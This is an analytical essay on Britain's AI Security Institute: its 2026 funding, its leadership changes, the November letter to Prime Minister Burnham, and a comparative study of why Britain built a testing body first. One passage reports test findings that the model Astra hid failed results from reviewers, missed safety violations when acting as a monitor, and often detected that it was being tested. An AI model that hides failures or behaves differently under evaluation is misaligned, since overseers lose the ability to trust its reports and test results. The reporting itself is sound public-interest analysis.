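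Burnham abolished DSIT, the ministry that housed AISI. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had not yet been reassigned, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. AISI still existed at the end of November, after two changes of prime minister, and its website still described it as part of DSIT.

Burnham showed some early signs of interest in AI. On 21 July he brought Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, into the Cabinet, according to Koopman's *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet* (2026). Narayan later said Burnham had done this because the government took the risks of AI seriously, though ministers tend to give favourable explanations for their own promotions.

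In September Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Public warnings from inside the industry had become much louder by then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on governments that month to "pace the frontier". In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan referred to "extraordinary predictions" the public had heard in recent weeks from AI companies and their employees. He did not attribute the government's concern to any AISI test.

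AISI's leadership was changing at the same time. Leung gave up both of her full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to a new government AI Taskforce, distinct from Sunak's, which had become AISI three years earlier. Burnham did not immediately name another AI adviser, so AISI lost its most direct link to No 10 as he was becoming interested in its subject.

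In the spring, AISI's interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ. By late November its directors were Nate Burnikell, who had been there since it was the Taskforce, and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser.

### What the government announced, and what AISI spent

On 24 October the chancellor, John Healey, announced an extra £120 million for AISI as part of his coming Budget. The money was for testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

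| Announced | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | £60 million a year | AISI's existing work | Four years from April 2026 |
| 24 October 2026 | £120 million extra | AISI's testing, research and standards | Not stated |
| Budget, autumn 2026 | £500 million extra | Testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils | Not stated |

How much the £120 million adds each year depends on the period it covers, which is not stated. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have about £100 million a year, two-thirds more than the government had planned. Over ten years, it would add only £12 million a year. The £500 million probably includes the £120 million, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

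None of these figures records actual spending. The financial year ends in March 2027, and by December 2026 no accounts showed what AISI had spent since April. In the spring, The Star put the government's total backing for AISI at £360 million but did not say which years this covered. In October, Narayan still put the number of technical experts at AISI at "over a hundred", so the team had not yet visibly grown with the new money.

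Healey also announced £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which would use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic would give it up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits would help the lab, but the government was accepting large gifts from two of the companies whose models AISI tests.

Burnham received AISI's letter five weeks after Healey's announcement and at least two months after making his G20 promise, so the letter cannot have caused either.

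### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell addressed the four-page letter to Burnham, and No 10 published it the next day. They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but said it might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

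*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the evidence behind the warning. OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

The companies supplied these figures, but AISI had also run its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. When AISI had Astra check transcripts for known safety violations, the model missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the checked model's written reasoning. This is worrying because companies hope to use AI to supervise other AI, and the extra information seems to have made Astra worse at this.

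In 85% of runs, Astra suspected that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so this finding makes all reassuring test results, including AISI's own, a little harder to trust.

De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that there were "no known methods" for making sure an AI model always acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They feared that AI development might accelerate while people became less able to monitor it. Their main judgement was that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it and that the harm could be serious, though they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain".

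Their claim was therefore weaker than a prediction that humans would lose control, and they gave no date or probability in the letter. It was still a striking claim for officials to make to a prime minister, particularly after their institute had spent three years studying the problem.

### Burnham's statement

The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the prime minister a few times a year. In the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham called his remarks "the start of a new conversation about AI". He quoted two passages of the letter, including the words "highly uncertain".

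But Burnham was less cautious in his own words. He told the MPs that AI that improves itself without human involvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters story, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), attributed this phrase to AISI's letter, but in Byrne's transcript it is Burnham's own comment. His office went further and warned of a "dangerous tipping point".

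Burnham proposed four principles:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- **AI for good:** governments and developers get the most benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

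Burnham wanted these to lead to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency. AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in mid-December, and would offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The Cabinet committee is the most promising part of this for AISI, because it commits some of Burnham's time and gives him a regular meeting where he can settle arguments between departments. It might partly make up for the confusion he caused by abolishing DSIT. But a prime minister can stop holding meetings, and when he spoke he had only announced the committee.

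### What the letter added

Burnham told the committee that AISI, conversations with other leaders, and the people running the AI companies had prompted his intervention. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He said that even people in the companies were worried about how fast things were moving and thought somebody needed to intervene.

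Burnham also had an immediate reason to worry about cyber-attacks. The week before, one had forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, and officials suspected that the attackers had used AI. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and he ordered a review of every department's cyber defences.

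The letter probably did not change Burnham's mind. It arrived the day before the hearing, and his office could hardly have drawn up four principles, a Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 overnight. Burnham said that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and his office mentioned conversations with AISI over several days. Most likely, AISI's directors were putting in writing advice he had already heard, knowing that he might publish it.

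AISI still made a difference. In spring 2023 Sunak had almost no experts in government who could check what company heads told him. When Amodei and Hassabis told Burnham in 2026 that progress was accelerating, he could ask more than a hundred government technical staff whether to believe it. AISI could also tell him how Astra behaved in its tests, which was better evidence than concerns raised over the phone.

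The letter also helped Burnham in public, because he could quote government scientists. If he had warned of disaster because Anthropic's chief executive had told him to, he would have met the suspicion that Sunak had faced, that the industry was setting the agenda.

As a body that tests AI, AISI benefits from alarm about it, so its directors had a reason to emphasise the danger, even though the extra £120 million was already promised. They repeatedly admitted uncertainty and acknowledged that nobody in their field knows how to make models reliably safe. Both admissions count in their favour, although the second is also an argument for more research money.

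The causal order partly reversed. Burnham's attention grew out of public warnings, cyber-attacks and the approaching G20 presidency, and would probably have grown without AISI. The institute gave him evidence and a credible way to present it. The Labour prime minister said it was "credit to Rishi Sunak" that Britain had AISI, "a global asset that is really helping us in this particular moment".

De Zoete's role makes it harder to separate the institute's influence from that of particular people. Three years after helping Sunak create AISI, he was its director and was warning another prime minister. It seems fair to say that the institute gave an experienced adviser a position from which to influence Sunak's successors, and also, as a critic might, that the same small circle was still deciding what prime ministers heard about AI.

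### Can an institute without powers still do its job?

Burnham's interest did not protect AISI's access to models. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The explanation in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

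The White House dropped its request 17 days later, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). British ministers did not decide when the interruption began or ended.

It came at a bad time for the government, which was already struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 23 October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose. She described an institute that kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but had to be cautious as calls for regulation grew.

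Narayan had offered a partial answer in his October speech. He recalled that early laws against child labour in British factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors. He argued that laws need capable institutions behind them, and that AISI was one.

The comparison defends AISI's expertise well but its position less well, because the factory inspectors had a law to enforce. AISI had far more than four experts, but no law required a company to let any of them in. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit the government to a law on frontier models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described plans to adjust legislation and improve responses to incidents.

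Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, drew a different lesson from the September dispute. They thought AISI had been highly effective but could no longer count on seeing models early. They wanted it to do more work that did not depend on access, such as helping British companies that check AI systems, setting requirements for testing AI used in power grids and other essential services, and studying how to trace what AI agents do. They also warned against overstretching its technical staff.

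These are sensible additions, and AISI already has some influence of this kind through Inspect, its free testing software. But these additions would not replace early access. If a new model can carry out a dangerous cyber-attack, the government needs to find out before criminals can use it, and better standards for British testing companies would not ensure that.

MPs were also pressing for more. Byrne's committee published a report on AI safety in mid-November, and at the hearing he told Burnham that the four principles echoed many of the committee's own. He then asked whether the companies would follow them, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that company leaders themselves wanted intervention. He did not say what would happen if a company refused, and his office said only that he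 had "asked" the companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Governments normally have two months to reply formally to a committee, so a full answer was not due until January.

A week after the hearing, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

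Reynolds's objection was reasonable against a law forcing companies to hand over models before release, because Britain is a small part of their market and an American company might launch there late. It is much weaker against a law giving AISI a permanent legal basis, as Labour had promised in 2024, because that would require nothing of the companies. Britain also had no AI law to deter them in September, when the White House asked them to keep their models from AISI.

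## Does leadership explain more than structural factors?

In 2023, Britain had an interested prime minister, a burst of alarm about catastrophe and some long-standing advantages at the same time, and nobody can rerun the year with one of them removed. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that a researcher in this position can only imagine the same case without the supposed cause or look for real cases that resemble it but lack the cause.

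Fearon describes the problem in terms of degrees of freedom, which are the number of cases minus the number of possible causes, minus one. When the result is negative, a researcher has no legitimate way to tell the causes apart. Britain is one case with three possible causes, which gives minus three. Adding five more governments raises the total to two, which is still low.

### Process tracing and most-similar comparison

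Process tracing means checking a proposed cause by looking for the evidence it should have left behind. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which are easiest to understand through a murder inquiry. Collier teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story.

A hoop test is one that the right explanation has to pass. A murder suspect who was abroad that night didn't do it, but being in town proves little, because thousands of other people were too. In a smoking-gun test, finding the weapon in the suspect's hand is close to proof, but not finding it doesn't clear him. Weak hints, such as a grudge, are straws in the wind. Clear film of the killing would be doubly decisive, because it would show who did it and rule out the other suspects. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, since the value of a clue depends on what the investigator already knows.

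The tests are most powerful when only one explanation can be true. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a companion set of exercises, also describes "coincident" explanations, which contribute to the same result independently. Sunak's interest and Britain's talent could easily have worked this way, so evidence that his interest mattered would not be evidence against the role of talent.

A most-similar comparison looks for the difference that might explain why two cases, alike in most respects, turned out differently. Seawright, in *Beyond Mill* (2018), considers this a very weak way to prove a cause. Comparing Britain with Canada, for example, would measure Sunak's effect correctly only if Britain without him would have done exactly what Canada did. Seawright notes that even identical-twin billionaires living in the same building would differ in ways that might matter, and two countries differ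 much more. He still thinks such comparisons are useful for clarifying concepts and for suggesting what makes a cause stronger or weaker. The comparisons below serve only those purposes.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Britain already had DeepMind, excellent universities and GCHQ, but its government had no team able to test a frontier model. By May 2024 it had one. The country's supply of talent could not have changed nearly as fast, since a doctorate alone takes three or four years.

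The idea that structural factors were enough by themselves therefore fails a hoop test. If they had been, some capacity should have existed before 2023, or at least have been growing. Factors that stay constant can't explain why a change came when it did, but they may explain how far it could go once it started. Britain already had the talent to hire, and a government that found the same money in a country without that talent would have hired much worse people.

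Sunak took office about a month before ChatGPT came out, so the dates are less useful for separating his influence from that of the alarm about AI. The order of events within 2023 is more informative.

Alarm could only have caused decisions that came after it. It is doubtful that it came before the £100 million decision of April 2023, but it clearly came before the Taskforce's change of purpose in June. So did Sunak's own interest, which he had already shown at the G7 summit in May.

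Ollie Ilott's move from the prime minister's private office to the Taskforce is the strongest evidence for the leadership explanation, because Sunak gave up a senior official. The move shows that Sunak's sponsorship was real, but not that the Taskforce would have failed without a sponsor or that no other prime minister would have done the same.

One slight sign that structural factors mattered is that Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was the first company to let the institute test models before release.

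No public evidence both confirms one explanation, leadership or structural factors, and rules out the other. A Treasury or DSIT paper from early 2023 might do so if it showed officials proposing a testing team before Sunak asked for one, or advising against it until he insisted. Such papers normally reach the National Archives after twenty years, so historians may be able to settle the question in the 2040s.

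### Six governments compared

The table compares Britain with five other governments. The entries for leaders' attention and structural advantages are judgements. The attention column excludes spending and covers leaders' other actions, such as holding summits or moving staff, because otherwise a large budget would count as both cause and effect.

The scores for control of money come from *Assessing the power of the purse* (Wehner, 2006), which measured how much power national legislatures have over budgets. Wehner scored each legislature out of ten on six questions, including whether it can change the budget, how long it has to examine the budget and how many researchers it employs, and converted the total to a scale of 0 to 100. A low score means the government can usually spend as it likes.

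| | Leader's attention to testing frontier AI, 2023 | Legislature's power over the budget | Structural advantages | Early money | Early staff and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | High: Sunak held a summit and gave up a senior official | 22.2 | Google DeepMind, universities, GCHQ | £100 million to start | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024; 16 models by November 2024 |
| United States | Medium: Biden signed an order, then left the work to others | 88.9 | Most leading companies, the most talent, the largest agencies | Up to $10 million a year | About a dozen staff in October 2024; two joint tests published that year |
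| Japan | Medium: led the G7's work on AI | 52.8 | Large economy, but no leading frontier developer | Unclear | About 30 staff in December 2025; mostly guides and tools |
| Canada | Low: a minister took the lead | 26.4 | World-famous AI researchers, close intelligence ties with Britain and America | C$50 million over five years | No decision on pre-release testing at launch in November 2024 |
| France | High for AI, low for catastrophic risk | 19.4 | Strong research, large intelligence agencies | Unclear | An evaluation centre, with little public detail by October 2024 |
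| European Union | Low: the AI Office came from a law, not a leader | No score | Huge market, power to regulate | €46.5 million to set up | Regulates as well as tests |

Canada is the best match for Britain. Its parliament has almost as little control over government spending, its intelligence agencies belong to the same Five Eyes alliance, and its AI researchers are at least as distinguished. Ritchie and colleagues trace the modern AI boom to 2012 work by Geoffrey Hinton and his students at the University of Toronto. Yoshua Bengio, who was warning publicly about catastrophe, ran a large institute in Montreal and advised the Canadian government. If talent, weak parliamentary control of spending and warnings from local researchers were enough, Canada should have acted early too.

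Canada's AI safety institute opened in November 2024, a year after Britain's, and was much smaller. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, first showed interest in a Canadian institute at Bletchley Park. When it opened, officials were still deciding which risks it would test for and whether it would ask to see models before release. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) put the whole budget at C$50 million over five years. More than half of that, C$27 million, went to a research organisation that funds academics.

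A shortage of money does not explain this. The institute's C$50 million came from a C$2.4 billion AI package, according to CTV News' *Federal government launching research institute for AI safety*, so it got about 2% of the total. Ottawa spent most of the rest on computing power. Champagne argued that the institute would build trust, which would encourage businesses to adopt AI and raise productivity. Michelle Donelan had defended the British Taskforce in almost the same terms in April 2023, before Sunak changed its purpose. Canada's institute looks rather like what the Taskforce might have become without that change.

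This comparison supports the leadership explanation, but it has at least two other explanations. Canada had no company like DeepMind. It also acted after Britain, which gave it a good reason to do less. Hemmadi reports that the leading companies wanted the institutes to work together to avoid having to submit models to each one. A smaller country could sensibly leave the testing to London and Washington and pay for research instead.

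That second problem affects the whole table. Araujo and colleagues write that the process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the first institutes, including the American and Japanese ones. The six governments are therefore not independent cases, and the true degrees of freedom are probably fewer than two.

A leader's interest in AI produces a testing body only if the leader wants one. President Macron took a strong interest in AI, and France's parliament scores even lower than Britain's for control of money. But he turned the summit series Sunak had started into an "AI Action Summit", and Araujo and colleagues report that France gave priority to innovation over safety. In the spring of 2023, Sunak was also already interested in AI, but the £100 million he had just put into it was mostly for growth.

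Japan was quick by most standards to create its institute, in February 2024, but gave it little freedom. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants. Its annual review, the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), contrasts this arrangement with Britain's, which put policy and technical decisions in one place inside a ministry. The Japanese institute takes instructions from several ministries and works out how to implement them. It has published careful testing guides and a free evaluation tool, but in March 2026 it still listed in-house AI evaluation as an ability to develop.

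More recently, Japan's leaders have tried to change this. A draft government plan called for "immediately" doubling the institute's staff of about 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister wants an institute of about 200 people, similar in size to Britain's. If Japan hires these staff, it will be a second case of capacity growing quickly once a leader wanted it, though Japan's leader had Britain's example to copy.

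The EU's AI Office is the best evidence against the need for a single leader. Officials in Brussels began designing a way to govern AI in 2021, before the alarm and without a leader like Sunak, and the resulting law gave the office powers that the British institute still lacks. The office received €46.5 million to set up, a little under half of Britain's £100 million, although it has to regulate AI across the whole Union as well as test models. This route was slower, and the office opened in early 2024, after the Taskforce had become a permanent institute. A sponsor seems to have been a way to get a testing body early and without a law.

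### How much more did Britain spend?

People often illustrate the gap between Britain and the United States by comparing the £100 million that Sunak gave the Taskforce with the American institute's $10 million. At $1.27 to the pound, the British figure is roughly 13 times the American one.

Britain also has far fewer people, 68 million to America's 335 million. Its $127 million comes to about $1.87 per person, compared with about 3 cents for America's $10 million, a ratio of over 60 to 1.

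Both figures overstate the gap, because the £100 million was a fund to start the Taskforce and last it more than one year, while the $10 million was a limit for a single year. The fair comparison is between one year's money and another's, and the answer depends on how long the £100 million lasted:

| Way of counting the British money | British money per year | Ratio to $10 million | Ratio per head |
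|---|---|---|---|
| All £100 million in one year | $127 million | 13 to 1 | Over 60 to 1 |
| £100 million over two years | $64 million | 6 to 1 | About 31 to 1 |
| AISI's actual budget for 2025/26, £66 million | $84 million | 8 to 1 | About 41 to 1 |

Eight to one is the best of these ratios because it compares two annual budgets, and it agrees with the Associated Press's estimate that the American body had about an eighth of the British institute's money. But it dates from two years after the decision it is supposed to illustrate. The ratio for 2023 and 2024 was probably nearer six to one, though nobody has published how much of the start-up fund the Taskforce spent each year.

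The Star compared £360 million (about $480 million) of total British backing with the American institute's $10 million for 2026. The resulting ratio of 48 to 1 exaggerates the gap because it compares several years of British funding with one year of American funding.

Spending per head shows how much effort a country is making, but it is a poor measure of its ability to test models, because a thorough test of a new model costs about the same whether the country has 5 million people or 500 million. Per head, Canada's C$10 million a year is about six times the American budget, but this does not imply that Canada is six times better at testing.

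The American total omits whatever the National Security Agency and the nuclear laboratories spent on testing AI, and the British total omits the institute's share of public supercomputers. The omitted American spending would have to be very large to reverse a ratio of six or eight to one. The American economy is several times larger than Britain's, so the size of the economy clearly did not decide the size of the institute.

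### The best case for structure

Defenders of the structural explanation could argue that Sunak paid attention to AI because of where he governed. This is a better argument than claiming that talent alone produced the institute.

DeepMind had been in London since 2010, and Ritchie and colleagues write that its progress began to cause concern in Britain about catastrophic risk from around 2012. By 2014 Stephen Hawking, in Cambridge, was warning that AI could end the human race, and that year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about that danger. By 2023 London had a community of founders, investors and researchers who knew one another and took the risk seriously. Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth came from this community, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could reach Downing Street within an hour. A prime minister in a country without these people might have read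 the same headlines but had no such experts to consult.

This argument is strong, and part of it is almost certainly right. Its weakness is that these people had been there for a long time. DeepMind was in London under four prime ministers before Sunak, and none of them built anything like the Taskforce. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligence and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane". The government's 2021 AI strategy did propose some work on catastrophic risks, in a section near the end.

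There was nothing very frightening to test before GPT-4, so the failure of earlier prime ministers to act is only weak evidence about Sunak. But the change in technology was worldwide, and Canada and France experienced it too, so it can't by itself explain Britain's response. DeepMind probably wasn't essential to the meeting of 24 May either, since two of the three visitors ran companies in San Francisco.

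GCHQ is a less convincing part of the structural case, at least for the early period. Its director's seat on the advisory board gave the Taskforce access to people who understood real attacks, and probably reassured allies that the Taskforce could keep secrets. Few other governments could offer the same, but the United States has a larger agency and France has capable ones, so intelligence agencies don't explain why Britain was first. GCHQ's reputation also didn't persuade the companies to hand over their model weights.

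The companies do not seem to have expected much from the British state either. Ritchie and colleagues report that Jack Clark of Anthropic said that two years earlier he would have thought a government testing body was "highly likely to go extraordinarily wrong". He changed his mind after seeing it work as quickly as a start-up. He would have had less reason to be surprised if the institute's credibility had come mainly from GCHQ's century of experience.

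By 2026 the institute had a reputation of its own. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) attributes its early access to Claude Mythos to the trust it had earned, and describes British capacity as the work of Conservative and Labour governments over three years. The institute had become one of Britain's structural advantages, but Sunak had created it as prime minister in 2023.

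Control of money is the strongest part of the structural case. The American Congress scores 88.9 on Wehner's scale, far above any other legislature, while the British Parliament scores 22.2. When Wehner was writing, the House of Commons had not defeated a government over its spending plans since 1921. Much of the gap between Britain and America probably comes from Congress's power over money and would have existed even if Biden had cared as much as Sunak did.

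France scores 19.4 and Canada 26.4 on Wehner's index of legislatures' power over budgets. The index draws on a 2003 survey and doesn't record who had a majority. In 2023 Canada's government relied on another party's votes and France's had no majority, though both still got their budgets through. Both governments could have found £100 million for a testing body and neither did, so the ability to spend money quickly doesn't explain why a government would want to spend it on testing AI.

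There is some general evidence that leaders and constitutions work together in this way. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked at countries whose leaders died in office. Such deaths are usually unrelated to the state of the economy, so any change in growth afterwards is more likely to come from the change of leader. They found that leaders affected growth, most of all in autocracies, where they faced few constraints. The result is only suggestive here, because Britain is a democracy and the study measured economic growth rather than the creation of public bodies. But a prime minister who has a majority and is spending a sum too small for most MPs to notice is about as unconstrained as a democratic leader can be.

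Biden had some interest but little control of money, and got a small institute. Canada's government had control but less interest, and also got a small one. Britain had plenty of both. If leadership and structure multiply each other's effects, we can't assign a percentage of the result to each, just as we can't say how much of a field's area comes from its length.

Sunak's leadership was more unusual than the structural factors. Several countries had good researchers, capable intelligence agencies and a government that controlled its own budget, but in 2023 only Britain also had a leader who put his own time into building a team to test frontier AI. That is a good reason to credit leadership more for Britain being first, and structure more for the quality of the people and how easily Sunak could get his way.

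### The same alarm with different results

The salience explanation has to account for why governments responded very differently to the alarming news of 2023, even though it spread worldwide.

Members of the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI to a law they were already debating. Negotiators then set stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models met at the time. Biden issued an executive order and gave the testing to NIST, the US government's existing standards agency. Japan used its G7 presidency to start international talks on AI. Canada produced a voluntary code for companies in September 2023, while its AI bill was stuck in a parliamentary committee.

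Most of these governments used whatever they already had, much as Kingdon would have expected. The EU had a draft law, Japan had the G7 presidency and Britain had the Taskforce. Alarm about advanced AI explains why so many governments acted within about a year, but not why Britain built a testing team.

But the alarm may have been stronger in some countries than in others. Hogarth's essay appeared in a London newspaper that ministers and officials read, and several of the best-known people warning about extinction were British. Policymakers in Westminster may have been more worried than those in Ottawa or Paris, although Canada had both Hinton and Bengio. Without comparable surveys of politicians from that spring, nobody can rule this out. If it is true, salience explains more than the comparison suggests.

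By holding the Bletchley summit, Sunak also created some of the alarm that other governments responded to. The institutes they founded later are therefore poor evidence that alarm leads governments to create such bodies without a leader pushing for them.

### Britain without Sunak, the alarm or DeepMind

Fearon's main worry about imagined cases is that it is hard to know what would have happened. He does not reject them, but he wants researchers to make them explicit and defend them. Changing as little as possible helps, because a small change late in the sequence of events leaves most of the real evidence usable.

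Sunak might easily not have become prime minister. In October 2022 Penny Mordaunt was competing with him to lead the Conservative Party, and Boris Johnson was considering a bid. If either had won, ChatGPT would still have come out a month later and the warnings would still have followed. Clifford would still have been chairing the government's research funding agency and would have tried to interest any prime minister in AI. There might well have been a taskforce, because a government desperate for growth had reasons to want one.

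Without Sunak, the fund would probably have stayed close to its original purpose. Johnson had already talked about killer robots at the United Nations without doing anything about them, and Mordaunt had no known interest in the subject. Someone would have had to turn a growth fund into a testing team, hire Hogarth, give up a senior official and overrule nervous civil servants about a summit, all within about six months. We can be fairly confident that Britain would not have had a well-funded testing body by the end of 2023.

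It seems quite likely that Britain would still have set up an institute in 2025 without Sunak, with £10 million or £20 million a year. The United States was working on its own AI policy, and the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to be stricter on AI than the Conservatives. But the Bletchley summit gave Washington a deadline. Without the summit, the American institute might also have come later, and Britain would have had less to copy.

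If there had been no public warnings about AI between March and June 2023, but ChatGPT had still been released and Sunak had still been prime minister, the government would very likely still have provided the £100 million. It would probably have spent most of the money on computing infrastructure and AI for public services, and some on reliability research. This counterfactual has the best evidence, because the government wrote down in April what it wanted the Taskforce to do.

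Public alarm deserves only moderate weight as an explanation, because it may not have been what moved Sunak. If he learned about the danger privately from Clifford or the company heads, he might have changed the Taskforce's purpose without any public alarm. But without that alarm, he would have found it harder to justify a world summit on a danger that hardly anyone had heard of, and harder to recruit researchers, who would not have spent the spring reading about it. Hogarth would have been an odd choice of chair without his essay.

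It is much harder to say what would have happened if DeepMind had not been in London. Its founders would have had to start it in California in 2010, or Google would have had to move it there after buying it in 2014. Either change would have come so early that it would have altered almost everything afterwards, including where hundreds of researchers lived, which start-ups they founded and perhaps whether British academics worried about AI at all. Any detailed prediction is therefore very uncertain.

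Without Google DeepMind in London, Sunak would still have had his links with Silicon Valley, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei would still have had reasons to meet him. A taskforce seems possible, but it would have had fewer people to recruit from and no large developer headquartered nearby. The clearest effect would have been on access to models. Without Google DeepMind's early cooperation, the institute might not have tested an unreleased model until Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, weeks before Sunak lost office.
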